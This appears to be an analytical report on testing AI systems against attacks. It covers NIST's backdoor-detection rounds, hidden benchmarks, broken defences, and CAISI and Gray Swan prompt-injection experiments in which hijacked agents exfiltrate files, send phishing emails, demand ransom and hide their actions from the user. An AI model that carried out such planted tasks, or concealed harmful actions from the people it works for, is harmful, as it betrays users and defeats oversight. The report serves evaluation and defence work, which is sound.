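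NIST later reran detectors from the February 2021 round on all three sets: 1,007 public models, 288 in the test set and 288 in the holdout set. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round's target. Anyone choosing by the public results alone would have picked the wrong version. In the cases NIST examined, scores on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

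Detectors that did well on hidden models of a familiar kind did not always do well on unfamiliar ones. NIST tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two, and the best detectors from August 2020 did poorly on the models from February 2021. One team's later detectors worked on a wider range of rounds, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But the final report lists overfitting, either to the public models or to the features of a particular round, as a constant problem.

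The scoring rule needed work too. NIST first used cross-entropy:

> penalty for one model = −ln(probability the detector gave to the right answer)

A detector that always answers "50%" has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. A detector that is 99% sure and wrong gets a penalty of 4.6 for that one model. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, but adjusting their probabilities took time they could have spent finding backdoors. NIST switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the February 2021 round, the better submissions from the two strongest teams averaged 0.90 and 0.91.

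Such figures can mislead a buyer, because half of NIST's models had backdoors and presumably far fewer of a real supplier's models do. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On NIST's models, 90% of its alarms would be correct, but if only one model in 100 had a backdoor, about 8% would be correct.

The detectors mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew. Neither method gave them confidence about today's large language models, which they call a "security crisis" because a trigger could be almost any text, or even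 a topic of conversation.

In the later rounds, teams also tried to remove backdoors. NIST scored them by fidelity:

> fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of ordinary performance kept

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor works. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard from late 2024 in which the entry with the highest fidelity on a hidden set of 21 language models left this rate at 66%, compared with 76% for NIST's sample entry. Another entry cut it to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is the score expected from guessing. Reese and colleagues say that removing backdoors completely is an unsolved problem.

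The hidden sets took a lot of computing time to build, and they shrank as models grew. Even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, and none of the three language model rounds had a holdout set. For the image round of February 2021, the test team calculated that its main settings allowed about 900 million different models, of which it could analyse around 300. A larger hidden set would cover more of these possibilities, but it would still contain only backdoors that the testers had thought of.

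### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, extends blind testing beyond faces and backdoors. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* presents it as an evaluation of model performance, and none of its first tasks involves an attacker, although Kelley described it as focused on safety analysis.

Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can obtain, together with a task, and learn how leading models do on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. NIST (2026) explains in its road map that this arrangement lets a neutral party run tests on data that the owner doesn't want to publish. A hospital, for example, could find out how well several models read its scans without releasing the scans.

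The first three tasks involve images. In the quantum task, the model takes part of a measurement from a quantum dot, a tiny structure that can hold single electrons, and outputs the probabilities that it shows zero, one or two dots. In the genome task, the model predicts from a picture whether other software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants. In the public safety task, it classifies three frames of video as showing an emergency or not.

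NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each task, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example model, an unnamed open-source release from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genome variant curation | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
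| Public safety events | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

On the genome task, the example model did worse than a model that always gave the same answer, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. The interval is narrow, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. On the public safety task, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom, so a second model that scored 0.05 might be no better than the first.

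NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will accept very few new tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. The second adds more types of task, the third increases the number of tests and models, and the fourth continues that growth as needs change. The road map gives no dates because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people want to take part. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated system. It also plans a public leaderboard that lists each model by name with its scores and their uncertainties. Unlike a confidential report, this would put pressure on the developers of low-scoring models.

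If a company supplied a secret test dataset and then entered its own model, it would know the answers in advance, so NIST should bar data providers from competing on their own tasks or at least mark their entries. NIST warns against expecting scores on these few tasks to carry over to new ones.

AITE could host an attack test without much change to its design. A data provider could supply photographs of road signs with stickers on them, and NIST could measure how many signs each model read correctly. Developers couldn't train on the photographs, but the stickers would be the same for every model rather than tailored to its weaknesses.

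### DualChem and its maker

DualChem, a chemistry test released in October 2026, also uses questions that developers haven't seen, but a company, Scale AI, built it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI developed the 600 questions with CAISI under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. The questions could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis that would work for a medicine or for something harmful. Experts chose them, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

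Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. It reports that models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even after recognising a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

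DualChem doesn't involve attacking the model, so a good result wouldn't show that it can resist a jailbreak.

Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models and held out, because models overfit to widely distributed tests. He is right, but secrecy also makes the choice of test builder matter more. Scale sells testing infrastructure to companies as well as governments. Its research arm, Scale Labs, works on both evaluation and post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. In 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale. Someone at Scale could give a customer or an investor an advantage by passing on questions, or just by describing the sort to expect, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

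Scale also has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Fenkell said that the company could build such tests "over and over again" across any field the government cares about, so it benefits when a test finds worrying gaps that call for more tests. None of this is evidence that Scale did anything wrong, and the government, not Scale, chose chemistry as the subject. There are also good reasons to involve the company, since few government offices could recruit enough chemists and run 30 models on their own.

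CAISI could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by using a holdout set like TrojAI's. It could ask chemists with no link to Scale to write another 100 questions to the same specification, keep them inside NIST, and compare each model's scores on the two sets. If one developer's models did much better on Scale's questions than on the government's, and other developers' models didn't, somebody should investigate. CAISI should also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outside chemists can check the answers.

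Running the test can also expose the questions, because companies usually offer their best models only through their own servers. If Scale tested such models in the usual way, their developers have already received the questions, though not the answers. An agreement to delete the questions would help, and CAISI's work with OpenMined on confidential evaluation is partly an attempt at a technical solution.

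### Attackers who don't need the test

All these precautions keep a test from developers. The stranger who puts stickers on a stop sign has no use for NIST's hidden photographs.

If a classifier withstood 20 sticker designs that NIST had kept secret, that would be better evidence of robustness than withstanding 20 published designs, because the vendor couldn't have prepared for the secret ones. But the classifier's score would still be only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

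A hidden test is most informative about attackers who don't study their target. Many real attackers don't, including some of the people who wore masks to fool ID.me. They use cheap, familiar methods, so an evaluator who collects a representative sample of these attacks can estimate how often they will succeed.

Blind testing is much less informative about attackers who study their target. Someone who wants to sell a backdoored model can download a published detector, try one backdoor after another against it, and ship a model that the detector labels clean. Reese and colleagues include triggers that adapt to defences, and backdoors hidden by cryptographic methods, among the problems that TrojAI left for others. To test a detector against such an attacker, NIST would have to let someone examine it and build backdoors to evade it.

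## Testing against attackers who adapt

A static test fixes its attacks before the evaluator examines the model. The case against relying on such a test has three premises:

1. Whoever chose the attacks in a static test did so without studying the model under test.
2. A real attacker can study the model first and then choose or rewrite the attack.
3. Rewriting an attack for a particular model often makes it succeed where standard attacks failed.

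If all three are true, a good static score shows that the model withstands attacks people had already thought of, but it is little evidence that the model would withstand new ones. A bad static score is more informative, because anyone can copy an attack that works.

The first premise is true by definition. The second holds for most products, since a criminal can buy the same road sign classifier as the bus company, or set up the same email agent with a mailbox and practise attacks on it. The third could easily have been false. If models had only a few weak spots, a long enough list of attacks would find them all and developers could fix them one at a time.

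### Defences that other researchers broke

Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from defences that did well in their designers' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on a form of gradient masking, which hides a classifier's weak spots without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

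The other two defences used adversarial training. With one of them, the classifier still classified 47% of its test photographs correctly under adaptive attack, and the designers' claims held up. The best classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard later did much better against pixel changes of about the same size.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. One is that a single-step attack does better than a many-step attack, and another is that a larger ε doesn't help the attacker. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test anyway, and point out that a defence can show none of the signs and still be masking its gradients. A standards body could easily make the same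 mistake by passing any defence that shows none of the signs.

By 2020 nearly all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless broke all 13 defences they picked from leading conferences. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an older defence. Such an attack works much like a static test against a new defence.

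Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. AutoAttack, from the same year, needs no adjustment and still showed that dozens of models were less robust than claimed. Automatic attacks can therefore catch many weak defences, but a defence that survives one may still fail against a person who has read its source code.

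The same thing has happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added instructions to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks, filtered its inputs and outputs, or ran a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When attackers could revise their text in response to results, most of the defences failed in more than 90% of test cases. One defence let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a public benchmark and 96% of the adaptive attacks.

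Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore don't show what an attack would cost a criminal. They also concede that filters can block unsophisticated attackers, so a defence that fails their test may still be useful.

### CAISI's hijacking experiment

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a test of the same idea on a complete agent. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking) and gives the agent tools to use in each. Each test pairs an ordinary request from a user with a harmful task planted in the data, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

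The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was among the most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's own results. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding harmful tasks: running a program from an untrusted address, sending the user's files in bulk to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. They could often get the agent to do all three.

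Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user requests in Workspace and tested them on other Workspace requests they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%.

The new attacks worked on the held-back requests, so the red team had not merely found wording suited to the requests it practised on. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know much about the victim's setup. A buyer with only the static result would have concluded that the new model was much more robust than its predecessor. That was true for the old attacks, but the buyer would have badly underestimated the risk from new ones.

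The experiment covers a single model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so neither figure describes a current product. CAISI also doesn't report how many hours the red team needed, so a buyer can't tell whether a criminal would need an afternoon or a month to reach 81%.

CAISI also examined five harmful tasks separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
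- sending a stranger a two-factor login code
- phishing everyone the user was meeting that day
- stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

That is a much smaller rise than the formula for repeated attempts would suggest. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

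> 1 − 0.43^25 ≈ 0.999999999

The average should have been almost exactly 100%. The attempts were probably independent, because CAISI repeated the same attacks on the same model and only the model's own randomness changed. The odds must therefore have differed greatly between cases. For example, if single attempts at the five tasks succeeded 95%, 90%, 85%, 15% and 0% of the time, the average would also be 57%. After 25 attempts it would be about 80%, because the first four tasks would almost always succeed and the last never would.

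CAISI therefore recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the average. The malicious script was easy to trigger and dangerous, since it could enable other attacks. Data theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than a harmless email, and the average gives both the same weight.

### The 2026 competition

One red team will miss attacks that other people would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded.

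In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email, a comment in a file or part of a web page. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker used a marketing message to tell the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

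Every model failed at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 looks less robust when results are counted by scenario. Participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The threat model gave attackers several advantages. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker would have to discover or guess. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to attacks of this kind. That is right about the attacker's information but not about skill, since the 0.5% is an average over everyone's attempts, including beginners'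 first drafts, and an expert could do much better.

Effort was also uneven, since participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000. However, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, with no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. Uneven effort is therefore unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference between the best and worst models. It might explain a small difference, such as the one between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

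Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and an Anthropic model came first. Hiding the names protected against favouritism by participants, but the choice of scenarios could still have happened to suit one developer. The involvement of rival developers and two governments makes this less of a worry. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the centre contributed to the method of analysis and will receive competition data to improve its own tests, which have included hijacking tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

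After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on robust ones, and none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

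A static test built from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look almost perfect. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from the less robust models, and only 2.5% of the whole set worked on Opus 4.5. The score depends on where the attacks came from as well as on the model, so anyone who publishes a fixed set should report its sources.

The average success rate was similar a year earlier. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition that Gray Swan organised and UK AISI hosted in March and April 2025, with nearly 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Gray Swan reports that the rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% across models. The similar averages don't show that robustness was unchanged, because the models, scenarios and participants differed, and the later competition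 also required attackers to hide what they had done.

### Government work on products and safeguards

CAISI and UK AISI also attack whole products. OpenAI says its voluntary work with them has included end-to-end security tests of products and joint red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. One result shows why a list of known attacks isn't enough. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers knew of two flaws in its agent software but thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique. OpenAI said a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

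A checklist that tested each flaw separately could have passed the product. The researchers succeeded because they looked at how its parts fitted together.

Some of this work is becoming automatic. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is one that works for many different requests. This weakens the claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, although theirs was about defences for image classifiers. In July UK AISI also published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents. (Its joint assessment with CAISI of the model Kimi K3, from the same year, measured the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not its robustness to them.)

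### When the attacks become a benchmark

Competitions are expensive, so testers have a reason to keep the best attacks and reuse them. TechFeed reports that Anthropic, Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI have developed a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injection attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaces an older benchmark on which Anthropic's models had come to do too well for the scores to be useful.

The new one may soon have the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, failed in 16.5% of cases, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that the previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 5.5%, and that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios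 for browser agents.

These scores are evidence that models can be made more robust, despite the broken defences. Opus 5 is very probably harder to hijack than earlier models, and many criminals who copy known attacks will fail. But the 1,130 attacks were written before Opus 5 existed, and developers in the 2026 competition received the data on attacks against their own models. They had good reason to train against those attacks, which is good for users but makes later scores on similar attacks less informative. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be about 2%, assuming the scenarios were a random sample.

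The evidence would be much better if an outside team attacked Opus 5 for weeks, with full knowledge of its defences, and found almost nothing. Schneier on Security argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

### Standardising the procedure

A standards body that accepts the argument against static tests can still write a standard. The standard can specify what the attacker can use and how to count the results, even though it can't list next year's attacks. The table applies this to the mailbox agent with example rules, and its last column gives published evidence that each choice affects the result.

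| What to specify | Example rule | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker sees the agent's replies but not its filters | One defence tested by Nasr and colleagues failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who didn't know how it worked, and 95% against one who did |
| Budget | 100 emails per task | In a Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one strong attack and 63% after 100 |
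| Skill | Three people who have passed a practical exam | On the same selected cases, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time and a large group of people 100% |
| Goals | Ten harmful tasks drawn from a published list | CAISI found large differences between five tasks |
| Success | The agent sends the invoices, whether or not the user could notice | In the 2026 competition, the agent often did the harm but failed to hide it |

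The Gray Swan figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The definition of success can change the size of the gap between models. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the other criteria, chiefly concealment. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, and that about a quarter of those met the other criteria. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable if only attacks that met all the criteria count, but about 8 times as vulnerable if all harmful actions count. A company that keeps its own logs of what agents do may care more about the second comparison.

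*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. The paper likens the usual practice to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Running more attacks won't make a one-attempt rate comparable to a best-of-100 rate, just as a larger sample wouldn't fix that trial.

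The evaluator also needs a rule for when to stop. UK AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. This makes sense when the test items are fixed, but in a search for new attacks, the results may look stable until someone thinks of a better attack.

In the 2026 competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of leveling off. Stopping halfway would probably have given a similar success rate per attempt, but perhaps fewer scenarios with at least one success. Fixing the budget in advance is safer, because an evaluator who stops when the results look good will tend to report overly favorable results.

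### Would two teams agree?

A measurement procedure is useful only if different teams who follow it get similar answers. Current tests are a long way from that. Two companies published results for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, and their rankings were exactly opposite:

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts (Anthropic's figures) | OpenAI's test of indirect injection, average success rate |
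|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The first column comes from Schneier on Security and the second from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The differences in OpenAI's column are small and could be partly due to chance, but Luna does far worse than Sol in Anthropic's figures. A buyer choosing between the two models would reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they used.

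Results for Opus 4.5 vary just as much. In the 2026 competition, 0.5% of attack attempts against it succeeded. In a browser test by Anthropic, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded when it had improved safeguards. All these figures can be correct because the tests measured different things.

None of these teams followed a shared procedure, so their disagreement shows that one is needed but not that it would work. Access, budget, goals and scoring are fairly easy to specify, but a team's skill is much harder. In the competition, one participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A team with that person would have reported a very different result from a team without them.

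Suppose one tester in five can find a strong attack within the budget, and that the agent fails in 81% of cases if the team finds it and 11% if it doesn't. (These are the two success rates from CAISI's experiment, but the one in five is invented.) The chance that a team of three finds the attack is:

> 1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

Two such teams would report the same figure only about half the time, even if both followed the procedure perfectly. With ten testers, each team's chance of finding the attack rises to 89%, and the two teams would agree about four times in five, nearly always on the higher figure. Larger teams make the result more repeatable and more realistic, but they cost more.

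Evaluators could avoid the problem by using a program as the attacker. Two teams that ran the same program with the same budget would get very similar results. But developers would soon train their models against it, and the test would become almost static again. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target. OpenAI already uses a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and TechRepublic reports that only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against Sol. An outsider can't tell how much of that low rate is due to Sol's robustness and how much to GPT-Red's limits.

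A better approach comes from metrology, where an institute can send identical samples to several laboratories and see how far their measurements differ. A standards institute could test red teams similarly by giving each one a reference agent with weaknesses it already knows about, and recording how many the team finds within the budget. The institute would have to replace the agent regularly, since its weaknesses would leak. The network of government testing bodies has begun developing common methods. UK AISI describes a 2025 exercise in which nine members, not including the United States, aligned their approaches to testing agents.

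For an important product, the institute could then commission several qualified teams and publish the range of their results instead of a single rate. If three teams with the same access and 80 hours each hijacked the mailbox agent in 20%, 35% and 60% of tasks, the buyer could see roughly how much the success rate depends on the attacker. The 60% would be the most useful figure for security, because a criminal can copy the best attack or hire the person who wrote it.

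## What a test result says about a system in use

Suppose several good red teams have attacked a road sign classifier and found that its robust accuracy against small pixel changes is at most 41%. A bus company that uses the classifier wants to know how often its drivers will get a wrong warning because somebody has tampered with a sign. To estimate this from the score, the company has to assume that the test used the kind of attack its buses will face, that the classifier works the same way in a bus as on the evaluator's computer, and that the vendor hasn't changed it since the test. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the company may underestimate or overestimate the danger.

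### Testing the attack that matters

To change individual pixels, an attacker has to get between the bus's camera and the classifier, and anyone who can do that could replace the whole picture. Someone using a sticker doesn't need that access, so a classifier's score against pixel changes is only indirect evidence of how well it withstands stickers.

There is little evidence about what real attackers do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites earlier researchers who knew of no concrete case in which a real attacker had used gradients to evade such software. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) pointed out that academics had carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice, so it was unclear who else would want to attempt them.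 Neither point is conclusive, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed.

Forged identity documents show the same gap. Software could withstand every small pixel change to a scanned driving licence and still accept a well-printed fake. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests for this with fraudulent documents. In its 2025 test of seven document checkers, one product met the target for rejecting fakes and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, so the results may not hold for a buyer in Texas. Biometric Update reported in *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* that accuracy in earlier DHS tests depended on the type of document, the state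 that issued it and the smartphone that photographed it.

Language model tests also often measure a convenient substitute for the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, warns that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

### The model and the product

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed the stickers against two public models and tried them on four popular cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign.

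In the original papers, the attacks worked on unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs. The other two, both against stop signs on the same car, worked every time. An owner of that car who relied on the overall success rate of 6.67% would have badly underestimated the risk.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still remembered it a minute later, and forgot it only once they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. To make the car see a fake sign, an attack needs to work only once. With ten independent moments, the chances might be:

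> hiding a real sign, if the attack works 90% of the time at each moment: 0.9^10 ≈ 35%
>
> showing a fake sign, if the attack works 10% of the time at each moment: 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

In a test of the model alone, the hiding attack would appear nine times as effective. Wang and colleagues calculate that some published hiding attacks, which succeed about 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measures, would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a system with this kind of memory.

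Memory can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, with stickers designed for other models. An attacker who bought one of the cars and practised on it might do much better.

For the mailbox agent, the product includes filters, permissions and perhaps a person who approves outgoing mail. Suppose an attack gets past the model 10% of the time, past the filter 20% of the time and past the reviewer 30% of the time. If these failures are independent, the attack succeeds against the product 0.6% of the time. But if the wording that gets past the model also tends to get past the filter and the reviewer, the rate could be as high as 10%. Separate tests of the three parts can't show how often their failures coincide, so testers have to attack the whole product.

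Permissions are easier to assess. An agent that can't send mail outside the company can't email invoices to an outside attacker, no matter how easily the attacker can hijack it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that ordinary security measures like this one can often deal with most of the risk.

Human review is less dependable, partly because software produces work faster than people can check it. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to look for security flaws in public code. The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, and found that how they organised the work mattered more than which leading model they used. They also reported that agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could validate them. The exercise measured usefulness in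 defence, not robustness to attack, but a reviewer with 400 outgoing emails to approve would face the same problem.

### When a result expires

A vendor can change a product quickly, and a score for one version may not apply to the next. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, differed greatly in their robustness to the old hijacking attacks. Adding a tool can matter just as much. The malicious program in CAISI's hijacking experiment was a threat only because CAISI had given the agent a command line on a simulated user's computer. A test of the same model with only email and calendar tools would have missed this risk.

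Customers can undo a developer's safeguards by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but a buyer who fine-tunes a current model should still repeat the tests instead of relying on the developer's scores.

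A useful test report would name the exact model version, instructions, tools and filters, give the date, and list the changes that would require a new test. If a vendor connects a mailbox agent to a calendar, for example, the evaluator should try hiding instructions in meeting invitations. Running a small set of old attacks after every update would catch obvious deterioration with little effort, but new attacks can make a result obsolete even if the product never changes.

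### Averages and rankings

CAISI's five hijacking tasks had very different success rates and consequences. The invented figures below show how much these differences can matter when choosing between two agents.

| Planted task | Loss if it succeeds | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email | £10 | 10% | 2% |
| Delete files and demand a ransom | £50,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Average attack success rate per attempt | | 5% | 1.5% |
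| Expected loss from one attempt at each task | | £1 | £500.20 |

If the figures are accurate, Agent B is by far the worse choice, even though its average is better. But if the 0% for Agent A comes from 100 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, with an expected loss of about £1,500. The test would then be too small to show which agent is safer.

To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than once in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about three million independent attempts without a success. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that for common harms, a modest test with no failures is strong evidence of safety, and can even be stronger evidence of safety than a single failure is of danger. For sufficiently rare harms, Kaur finds that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the required evidence. Kaur also audited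 eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For the ransom task, removing the agent's permission to delete files would be much more convincing than another thousand attempts.

Rankings have a similar weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues include in a threat model a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, which makes explicit how much each kind of attack counts. Suppose classifier A has a robust accuracy of 70% against pixel changes and 30% against stickers, while classifier B has 50% and 45%. If pixel changes have weight w in the overall score:

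> A's score − B's score = 20w − 15(1 − w)

A ranks first when w, the weight given to the attack that doesn't use stickers, is above about 43%. A leaderboard that weights the two attacks equally would give A 50% and B 47.5%, but a bus company worried only about stickers should buy B, because for that company w is zero.

### Training to the test

Once buyers use a score, vendors have a reason to raise it by whatever method is easiest. A mailbox agent that refused to open messages from strangers would score very well in a hijacking test but would never read a message from a new customer. Evaluators should therefore also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes while under attack. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies equate refusal with safety, although researchers increasingly question this.

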